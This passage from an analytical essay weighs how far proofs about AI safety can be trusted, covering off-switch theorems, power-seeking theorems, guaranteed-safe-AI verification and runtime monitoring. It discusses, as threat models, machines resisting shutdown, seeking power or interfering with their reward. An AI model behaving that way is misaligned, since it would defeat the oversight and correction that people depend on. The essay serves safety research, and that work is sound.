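| The failure rate when they are wrong falls from 20% to 2% | 0.1001% |

To help judge whether 5% is a reasonable amount of doubt, Ord and colleagues collect some evidence on how often careful work goes wrong. By one statistical estimate, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. A safety analysis for the RHIC collider at Brookhaven put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year, but the argument took about 30 steps. If each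 step had a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Two researchers did find a flaw in it, after the collider had been running for five years.

A computer can check a formal proof line by line, which removes most of the risk of a faulty calculation, but it can't check whether the model is adequate. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics, but their model left out lithium-7's contribution, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. For theorems that assume a human who never errs, 5% is far too low an estimate of the chance that the model is inadequate, because every study that measured people's errors found many.

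The 20% chance that the machine resists if the assumptions fail is harder to defend. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what the equivalent figure should be for colliders. Ours should be close to the estimate we would have made without the proof, adjusted for what we know about how the assumptions fail. If their failure reverses the result, the machine will nearly always resist, and the total probability of resistance rises to about 5%. If their failure only removes the guarantee, the right replacement for the 20% could be anything. The total of 1% is therefore mostly our earlier opinion, reduced by our confidence in the proof.

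*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies similar reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, where one physicist had spoken of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. The paper quotes another physicist, Lisa Randall, who regards a prediction of low risk as meaningless when the assumptions behind it are much more uncertain. "Meaningless" goes too far, because the proof in the example lowered our estimate of the risk from 20% to 1%, which is a large improvement even though 1% is still far above one in a million.

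Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may be flawed. In their main example, they revise a report's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from one in a billion to one in a million. Someone who is 90% sure that this revision is wrong should still estimate the chance at about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### How much evidence is a proof?

A proof can change what we should believe about real robots, because it shows that its conclusion is at least as probable as all its assumptions being true. If there is a 30% chance that all the assumptions hold, there is at least a 30% chance that the robot will defer.

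Suppose someone proves that the robot does not defer, using different assumptions that also have a 30% chance of holding. The chance that the robot defers is then at most 70%. Together, the two proofs place that chance between 30% and 70%, so a reader who began at 50% has no reason to change their estimate.

Often only one of the two proofs exists, because nobody has looked for the other. *Chameleons* (Pfleiderer, 2020) describes how this happens in finance and economics. Researchers know it is wrong to pick only the data that support a conclusion, but a reasonably skilled theorist can do the same with assumptions, by asking what must be true for some policy to be optimal. Pfleiderer concludes that we can't infer anything definitive about the world from the existence of a model, since one can be built for almost any result.

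Pfleiderer's main example is a paper whose title states that high leverage, or funding mostly by debt, is optimal for banks. The model leaves out taxes, deposit insurance and managers' bad incentives, and its main results are for banks whose assets carry no risk. Pfleiderer compares it to an imaginary paper proving that people should drink alcohol during all their waking hours, in a model without liver disease or drunk driving. *The Economist* nevertheless used the word "show" when it reported the paper's claim that banks are better off highly leveraged. Pfleiderer calls a model a *chameleon* when people present it as a finding about the world but defend it as a theoretical exercise when somebody questions its assumptions.

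We can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much this sensitivity should lower our confidence. We multiply the odds of a hypothesis by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose we start out 50% confident that future machines will defer to people. If they will, each plausible model has a 70% chance of yielding a proof of deference. If they won't, the chance is 40%. In either case, the result from one model doesn't affect the chances for the next.

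| How the theorem came about | Chance of this if machines will defer | Chance if they won't | Our confidence afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The researcher tried one model | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| The researcher tried up to three and published only a success | 97% | 78% | 55% |
| The researcher kept trying until one worked | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| The third model worked, and the researcher also reported two failures | 6% | 14% | 30% |

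The theorem can be identical in all four rows, so a reader who sees only the finished proof usually can't tell which row applies. In the third row, the theorem is worthless as evidence about machines, because the researcher would have found it either way. In the last row, it comes with enough unfavourable evidence to lower our confidence.

Pfleiderer notes that theorists may choose convenient assumptions without meaning to, and he isn't accusing anyone of dishonesty. He also defends working backwards from a result when everybody can see that the theorist did so. For example, Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller worked out what one has to assume for a firm's mix of debt and shares not to affect its value, which showed economists where to look for reasons it might.

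Most proofs about correctable agents are of this open kind. Researchers want an agent that accepts shutdown and look for assumptions that produce one. This is harmless when the designer can make the assumption true. Searching for a suitable learning rule doesn't weaken a proof that Q-learning does not teach a robot to avoid interruptions, because an engineer can use Q-learning. But nobody can ensure that a human never errs, or that a weaker machine gives a warning before every dangerous one appears. The table applies in full to these assumptions.

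Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, reply to Pfleiderer that economists should test doubtful models rigorously instead of rejecting them in advance for their assumptions. That is good advice where tests are possible, but Pfleiderer thinks economists overestimate how often they are and underestimate what they already know. He uses a known trading loss, rather than a formal test, to challenge the theory that banks need fragile funding because a manager who tried to extort money from the bank would set off a run by its depositors. In 2012, JP Morgan lost about $6.2 billion on bad trades and no run followed. He concludes that a threat to extort a similar sum wouldn't have set one off either, so something else must be restraining the bank's managers.

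We can test even less about machines that nobody has built, so we have to rely more on checks such as comparing the off-switch theorems with people's measured error rates.

### "Always", "usually" and "impossible"

The 5% chance of error that multiplied a one-in-a-million risk by 10,000 barely changes a moderate estimate. For example, the cleaning robot avoids shutdown under 75% of reward functions in the model. If there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong, and the true share would then be 50%, the estimate falls only to 73.75%.

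"Usually" claims are therefore robust to small doubts of this kind, but the doubt may not be small. The 75% figure assumes that goals are drawn uniformly, and few people would be 95% confident that this assumption is adequate for trained machines. If we give it a 50% chance of being adequate, and think that only 25% of robots would avoid shutdown if it isn't, the estimate falls to 50%.

A single exception refutes an "always" claim. Since small violations of the assumptions are nearly certain, we should have almost no confidence that a real machine will behave in a certain way for *every* goal or *every* belief it might have. But exceptions may still be rare. The cleaning robot's 75% hardly changed when 1% of its movements went wrong. We therefore shouldn't lower our confidence in a "usually" claim as much as in an "always" claim. It would be equally wrong to cite the proof of an "always"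 claim when the evidence supports only "usually".

If a proof shows that *failure* is impossible, the first term of the formula is zero and all of the risk comes from the second. As Ord and colleagues point out, when a report concludes that a disaster is impossible, this means only that it is impossible if the argument is right.

A false assumption weakens the conclusion less when the proof shows that a safe design is impossible. Avoiding the assumption removes one obstacle, but somebody still has to find the design. If there is a 30% chance that designers can avoid an assumption of an impossibility theorem, and a 20% chance that they will then find a design that works, the chance of a working design is only 6%. Thornley, for example, proposed agents with incomplete preferences, to which two of his own theorems don't apply, but he needed several new premises to argue that these agents wouldn't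 resist shutdown.

P(A), the chance that the argument is sound, depends on whether the result is a knife-edge or a threshold result. Suppose we know only that Alice's error rate is between 0 and 40%, with every value equally likely. The robot that is 60% confident she wants the hotel keeps asking her as long as her error rate is below about 31%, so the assumption it needs has a 77% chance of being true. For the 90% confident robot, whose limit is about 1.2%, the chance is 3%. A robot that is certain has a reason not to bypass her only if she never errs, and the probability that her error rate is exactly zero is zero. The first term of the formula is then zero, so the theorem gives us no reason to expect that robot to defer.

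Not every knife-edge result should lower our confidence this much. Some assumptions can hold exactly, such as which learning rule a program uses. When a quantity is only slightly off, the harm may also be small, as when the robot books a hotel without asking Alice because it is certain, correctly, that she will like it.

### When several assumptions have to hold together

Most theorems have several assumptions, and the probability that all of them hold depends on how they are related. If six assumptions are each 90% likely and independent, all six hold with probability 0.9⁶, about 53%. If they tend to fail together, the figure can be as high as 90%. If each fails only when the others hold, it is 40%.

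The lowest of these figures comes from adding up the doubts, six times 10%, and subtracting from 100%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, try both this method and multiplication on part of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. The part has seven components that need a probability. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, they would have to be about 99.3% confident in every component, whichever method they used. They expect this to be extremely difficult, and the fragment is a small piece of a much larger argument. (They list independence among the assumptions of both methods, but adding up the doubts gives a valid lower limit however the components are related.)

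If the combined probability is low, this argument can't support much confidence in its conclusion by itself, though the conclusion may still hold for some other reason.

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, written for a prize competition, Cohen estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe if developers deploy artificial general intelligence by 2070. He bases the estimate mostly on an argument that he and his colleagues made from six assumptions about agents that interfere with their reward. He lists the ways in which humanity might survive and gives each a credence that he considers generous.

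| Route to survival | Credence |
| --- | --- |
| Governments ban the dangerous kind of agent and enforce the ban | 20% |
| One group stops everybody else, using conventional means or weaker AI | 15% |
| One group stops everybody else, using an advanced AI that avoids an assumption | 13% |
| Without any ban, almost nobody builds such agents carelessly | 3% |
| Careless people build them, but every one happens to break an assumption | 10% |
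| Total | 61% |

That leaves at least a 39% chance of catastrophe. Adding the credences assumes that no two routes to survival can happen together, which gives the highest possible chance of survival. If the routes were independent, the chance of survival would be about 48% and the chance of catastrophe about 52%. So dependence between the routes can't bring the chance of catastrophe below 39%, as long as each credence is an upper bound.

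But each credence already includes a judgment about dependence. For the first route, Cohen's essay lists 13 conditions. Twelve each require a country or bloc to have a suitable law or, in two cases, to be somewhere nobody able to build advanced AI wants to live. The last is that the researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber finds nowhere he would like to move that would let him build such an agent, or retires first. Cohen gives each condition a probability between 50% and 90%. If they were independent, all 13 would hold about one time in a thousand. Cohen is more generous to his opponents and says 30%, because he hopes that countries would act together, then lowers this to 20% to allow for enforcement.

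Only the last route concerns the theorem-like part of his argument, and there dependence could work against him. He gives a 40% chance that the second assumption, that the agent weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally, fails for at least 40% of the relevant agents. He gives a 25% chance that the third fails for at least 35% of them, and a 30% chance that the fourth fails for at least 30%. The chance that all three fail this widely is 3% if they are independent, but it could be as high as 25% if whatever weakens one also weakens the others. The three shares of agents add up to 105%, so if the failures overlapped as little as possible, every agent would break at least one assumption and none would be dangerous in the way the paper describes. If the failures fell on the same agents, up to 60% of agents would break none of the three.

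The chance that all agents are harmless also depends on how similar their designs are. Suppose ten careless groups each build an agent, and each agent has an 80% chance of breaking an assumption and so being harmless. If the designs are independent, all ten are harmless about 11% of the time, which is close to Cohen's figure. If all ten groups copy one design, all ten are harmless 80% of the time.

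His headline figure, a risk above 35%, holds only if the five credences add up to less than 65%. They add up to 61%, so raising them by four points in total would overturn it. Raising the last credence from 10% to 25% would lower his minimum risk to 24%.

Cohen also treats the paper's reasoning as certain, since he counts every case in which the assumptions hold as a catastrophe. The formula of Ord and colleagues applies here too. If there is a 20% chance that the reasoning fails, and the risk would then be 10%, his 39% becomes about 33%. Cohen would answer that his credences are deliberately optimistic and that he left out other reasons advanced AI may be dangerous. Both replies are fair, but they rest on his general view of AI, not on the six assumptions. His estimate is still useful because a critic can see exactly which number to dispute.

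### Do alarming theorems deserve the same discount?

Ord and colleagues point out that doubt about an argument lowers very high probability estimates just as it raises very low ones. Suppose a proof puts the chance of failure at 99.9999%, but we allow a 5% chance that its assumptions are wrong and a 20% chance of failure if they are. The overall chance of failure falls to 96%, which reduces the odds against safety from a million to one to 24 to one. With the same allowances, a proof that gives odds of a million to one in favour of safety supports odds of only 99 to one. Ord and colleagues also expect bias on both sides, since an advocate of an experiment hopes to find it safe and a protester hopes to find it dangerous.

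The case for treating reassuring and alarming proofs differently starts from how they affect decisions. Suppose deploying a machine would bring a gain of 1, and a catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000. Deployment is then worthwhile only if the risk is below about 0.1%. If discounting the reassuring proof raises our estimate of the risk from one in a million to 1%, deployment is no longer worthwhile. Discounting the alarming proof doesn't change the decision, because even if we gave it only a 1% chance of being relevant and saw no other danger, the risk would still be ten times too high.

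*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the larger a possible AI disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously. The paper compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the launch. Critics might object that the engineers had objective probabilities and AI researchers don't. The paper replies that the difference is one of degree, because risk managers, for whom doing nothing is also a choice, often have to work with rough and contested estimates.

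One objection is that this principle would forbid almost anything, since one can always imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh its tiny probability, a problem philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply works only if those probabilities have support apart from the theorems under discussion. If someone believes in a 10% risk because of a power-seeking theorem, and then excuses the theorem's weak assumptions because a 10% risk is so serious, they have used the same evidence twice.

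Ord and colleagues point out that nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. But with no plausible way for this to happen, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two risks cancel. A machine that resists its operators is a much more plausible danger than a pencil, but their point still applies to AI when both choices carry great risks. If a machine might prevent a deadly pandemic, keeping it switched off because of a false alarm could also be catastrophic, and the reason to favour the alarming theorem weakens or disappears.

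Thorstad would discount the alarming theorems *more*. He points out that people use them to support a much stronger claim than the one proved, namely that many agents would pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control. He thinks so strong a claim needs a correspondingly strong argument. It takes several more steps to get from a theorem about keeping options open to a disaster. If 75% of machines avoided shutdown, half of those would harm people to do so, and one in ten of those succeeded, fewer than 4% of machines would meet all three conditions. He adds that some of the dangers in these models have simple technical fixes, so a proof that a threat exists doesn't show that it will last.

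Reassuring theorems have missing steps too, such as the one from a single decision about a hotel to years of use by people who get tired of answering questions. An argument that justifies deploying a powerful machine also has to cover nearly every situation the machine will meet, while a warning can rest on one realistic situation in which things go badly wrong. When a conclusion loses its guarantee and "always" becomes "sometimes", a reassurance may therefore become useless, while a warning is still a reason to investigate.

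A theorem that depends on small modelling assumptions is a much weaker reason to predict disaster than to start checking for it. Thorstad is right to demand a strong argument when someone offers a theorem as grounds for expecting catastrophe, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* is right about when to start checking. The 4% in the example above is a poor basis for a forecast, since two of its three factors are invented, but it would be far too high for a developer with no better figure to ignore.

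## What is a theorem worth if its conclusion is fragile?

Any proof that a machine will defer to people has to assume something about how the machine decides and what it knows. Neth argues that this puts researchers in a dilemma. They can prove an interesting guarantee if they make strong assumptions, for example that the machine maximises expected utility, updates its beliefs perfectly and can always tell what people want, but many real machines may not satisfy those assumptions. With weak assumptions, a theorem covers more machines but proves little about them. Neth accepts that some assumptions may be "just right", but thinks it unclear whether anyone can find them while we know so little about future AI agents.

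The dilemma has most force against guarantees that cover every machine. Russell saw the off-switch theorem as an important step towards "provably beneficial AI", and Neth answers that a robot that defers most of the time isn't good enough for that. The dilemma has less force against threshold results, because researchers can weaken an assumption gradually and see what they lose. Suppose Rob's prior for the hotel is spread evenly over a range of 100 points. If Alice never errs, Rob asks her unless it is certain whether she wants the hotel. If we assume only that she errs at most 1% of the time, we can still prove that Rob asks when it is between about 9% and 91% confident that she wants it. If she errs up to 10% of the time, the range is 25% to 75%. Neither theorem is empty, but a weaker assumption about Alice requires a stronger one about Rob, and somebody still has to make sure that Rob's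 confidence is reasonable.

### What fragile theorems are good for

One informal argument is that a machine that is unsure what we want will let us switch it off, because it can learn from us. Listening and obeying sound like one step here, but they are separate in the formal version, where the confident Rob listens without obeying. Even if the game is unrealistic, it shows that the claim that a machine will obey needs its own argument.

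Theorems can also refute claims that something is impossible or inevitable, and a single unrealistic model is enough. In the off-switch game, a goal-directed robot prefers to leave its off switch alone. This refutes the claim that any machine with a goal must resist shutdown because it can't achieve the goal when it is off. Neth's example refutes the opposite claim, that uncertainty guarantees deference. But the off-switch theorem doesn't refute the weaker claim that the machines companies are likely to build will resist shutdown.

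A fragile theorem can show designers what to measure. They might otherwise record only how often supervisors make mistakes. The off-switch results show that this figure means little unless designers also know how confident the machine is, and that refusing good actions has different effects from approving bad ones. Negative results can also guide practice. To support continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, presents a proof that extends Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI.

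### Conclusions that hold in several models

Philosophers of science have a method for checking whether a model's result depends on its simplifications. The biologist Richard Levins proposed it in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), where he suggested studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If they all lead to the same result, it probably doesn't depend on the details of any one model.

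Vito Volterra's model of predators and prey has both a fragile and a robust conclusion. The two populations rise and fall in endless cycles, and killing both species at random leaves more prey and fewer predators on average. If the modeller adds even a slight limit on how many prey the environment can support, the cycles die out, but the effect of indiscriminate killing remains. Michael Weisberg uses this case in *Robustness Analysis* (2006) to describe robustness analysis, in which researchers look for a result that several models share, find the common structure that produces it, and state that the result follows wherever that structure exists, other things being equal.

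Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that if every model in a set is false, it is unclear why their agreement should count as evidence of truth. The models may agree only because they share a false premise. William Wimsatt had already described such a case in 1981. Several models agreed that natural selection between groups of organisms is a weak force, but they shared a simplifying assumption about how migrants mix, and that assumption itself worked against group selection. Weisberg answers that agreement between models doesn't confirm a result by itself, and that researchers also need evidence that the models' common structure exists in the world.

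### Testing two of the conclusions

The conclusion that the robot always defers fails this test once the human can err. A more promising conclusion from the off-switch literature is that a robot asks before acting when it expects the human's answers to prevent more in harm than they block in gains. This conclusion holds for both the noisily rational human modelled by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and the anti-rational human modelled by Wängberg and colleagues.

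It also holds in the File Deletion Game, where the assistant doesn't ask even a perfectly rational user about everything. The assistant expects running legacy code to bring 1.5 in gains and 0.5 in losses. The user's answers would block all of the gains and prevent none of the losses, so it doesn't ask. With modern code, her answers would prevent all 2.5 in expected losses and block no gains, so it asks.

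But these models also share the premise that the robot maximises the human's expected utility by its own estimates. The conclusion comes close to restating that premise, and fails without it. Suppose a hotel is worth 10 to Alice with probability 75% and −10 otherwise, and she refuses every hotel she would dislike and 40% of those she would like. Her refusals block 3 points of expected gains and prevent only 2.5 points of expected harm, so an ordinary robot books without asking. The cautious Rob, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes, scores asking at about 2.03 and booking at 1.25, so it asks. The off-switch models therefore give good support for a claim about how human error affects robots that maximise the human's expected utility, but no evidence that anyone will build such robots.

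The power-seeking literature also has an apparently robust conclusion, that most goals give a machine a reason to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove a version for optimal agents, Turner and Tadepalli for agents that needn't be optimal, and Krakovna and Kramar for trained ones. Though their models look quite different, all three results count rearrangements of values or settings, and they apply to real machines only if those rearrangements are about equally likely. As with the group-selection models, the conclusion depends largely on a shared premise.

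A better test is to see what can be derived without the premise. *The Veto Variable* does this by deriving its incentive without a distribution over goals. The remaining claim is conditional and drops the word "most": an agent that expects to lose by being stopped has some reason to prevent it, other things being equal.

### Proofs about an explicit model of the world

Some researchers want to base the safety of real systems on proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The result may be a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark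 and Omohundro, 2023) had gone further, calling provable safety the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could list a set of possible human behaviours instead of predicting exactly what people will do, and that the verifier should check the specification against every behaviour in the set. Suppose the model allows Alice any error rate up to 10%, and the specification requires Rob to prefer asking before it books. A Rob that is 60% confident passes because it prefers asking at error rates up to about 31%, but one that is 90% confident fails because its limit is about 1.2%. The verifier can therefore reject a design whose safety depends on Alice almost never making mistakes.

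Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. At the lowest level, developers have no model and leave their assumptions implicit in the training data. The levels above include learned simulators, causal models that human experts have audited, and models verified against the laws of physics. The top level also has no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. This is the extreme case of the weak-assumption side of Neth's dilemma. Dalrymple and colleagues think this much rigour may suit a component such as a sensor, but not social phenomena.

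They also propose lowering the guarantee to account for errors in the model. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a policy that provably stays safe for *n* steps in the model should stay safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At one error in 1,000, this gives 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. To get 99% for a thousand steps, ε must be about one in 100,000.

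The hard part is then to establish ε. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, argues that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a world model is safe, because errors in memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions. A capable AI could also make ε larger, because searching through many plans for one that passes the verifier makes it more likely to find a plan whose danger the model doesn't predict.

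### Critics of guaranteed safety

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to show that the software of NASA's Perseverance lander wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. Removing every software fault would therefore lower the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

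Dickson doubts that anyone can model the most serious AI threats soon. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, he argues, researchers would have to simulate it inside a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell. A commenter called this argument a straw man, because the proposals include DNA synthesisers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. That would need only a list of forbidden sequences and a machine that follows it. This is far easier, as the commenter says, but the proof wouldn't protect against a pathogen missing from the list.

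In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but thinks its supporters promise too much. He objects that if you rely on a world model, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather people used the time to work out directly what could go wrong and why.

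Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. Testing relies on them too. A million miles of safe driving is good evidence about a self-driving car only if other drivers keep behaving as they did during the test, but they may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them.

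This reply is right, but it doesn't answer Hatfield-Dodds's objection, because a plain list of threats also makes assumptions explicit and takes much less work. The off-switch results suggest a better answer. A list can include "Alice may answer wrongly", but finding out how many wrong answers a particular robot tolerates requires a calculation. Whether the calculation is worth the effort depends on how many of the important assumptions researchers can express in numbers. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that formally defining harmful advice from a chatbot would require a very detailed world model.

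Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but people might be unable to read the AI's own model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when a model has to include human behaviour.

Since then, AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This fits Dickson's expectation that AI would help more with proving than with modelling the physical world. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research area, but notes that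 models based on physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

The largest test of the idea has also moved towards software. *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme run by the British research agency ARIA, has cancelled a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, such as power grids, and now concentrates on cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, attributed the change to AI progressing faster than he had expected, so it doesn't show that the physical models failed. But the best evidence for the approach still comes from software, where its critics already agreed that formal verification works.

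### What a safety result should report

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work lies in choosing and checking assumptions. In the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on this work. She wants tools that help people find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

The seL4 developers publish a list of what their proof assumes. Researchers who publish safety theorems could do the same and state, for each assumption, the smallest change that would reverse the result. The table lists these changes for the result that Rob asks before booking, when his prior runs from −40 to 60 and 5% of Alice's answers are wrong.

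| Assumption | Value in the model | Change that reverses the verdict | How to check the assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice's error rate | 5% | A rate above about 31% | Ask her about cases where the right answer is known |
| Penalty for asking | 0 | A penalty above 6.7 | Measure the time and attention she spends |
| Rob's prior | −40 to 60 | An upward shift of more than about 21 points | Compare Rob's past predictions with how she rated the hotels |

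Such a table can mislead if it changes only one assumption at a time. An error rate of 20% and a penalty of 4 are each well within their limits, but together they reduce the value of asking to 8.8, below the 10 that Rob expects from booking at once, so the verdict reverses. Researchers should also look for the smallest combination of changes that reverses the result, and state whether a limit applies to one machine or to all of them. AI provers could make these searches routine by retrying the proof under each altered assumption.

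A safety case also has to connect the theorem to a particular machine. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an undated essay on assurance, recommends that every safety claim specify the system, its intended use, the threats and the assumptions. It separates the claim that a failure didn't occur in 10,000 tests from the claims that it won't occur in use and that it can't occur at all. A theorem can establish that a failure is impossible in a model, but its authors need further evidence to claim even that the failure won't occur in use. Ammann adds that people who rely on a proof need good reason to believe that it is about the system in front of them.

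Some assumptions can change after deployment. Ammann proposes monitoring a system while it runs to check whether its observations still fit the model. For Rob, this could mean testing Alice regularly and suspending Rob's permission to book if her error rate approaches 31%. Monitoring works less well when a single mistake is permanent. If Rob is considering a plan that would turn the sky orange, people have to check the assumptions before it acts.
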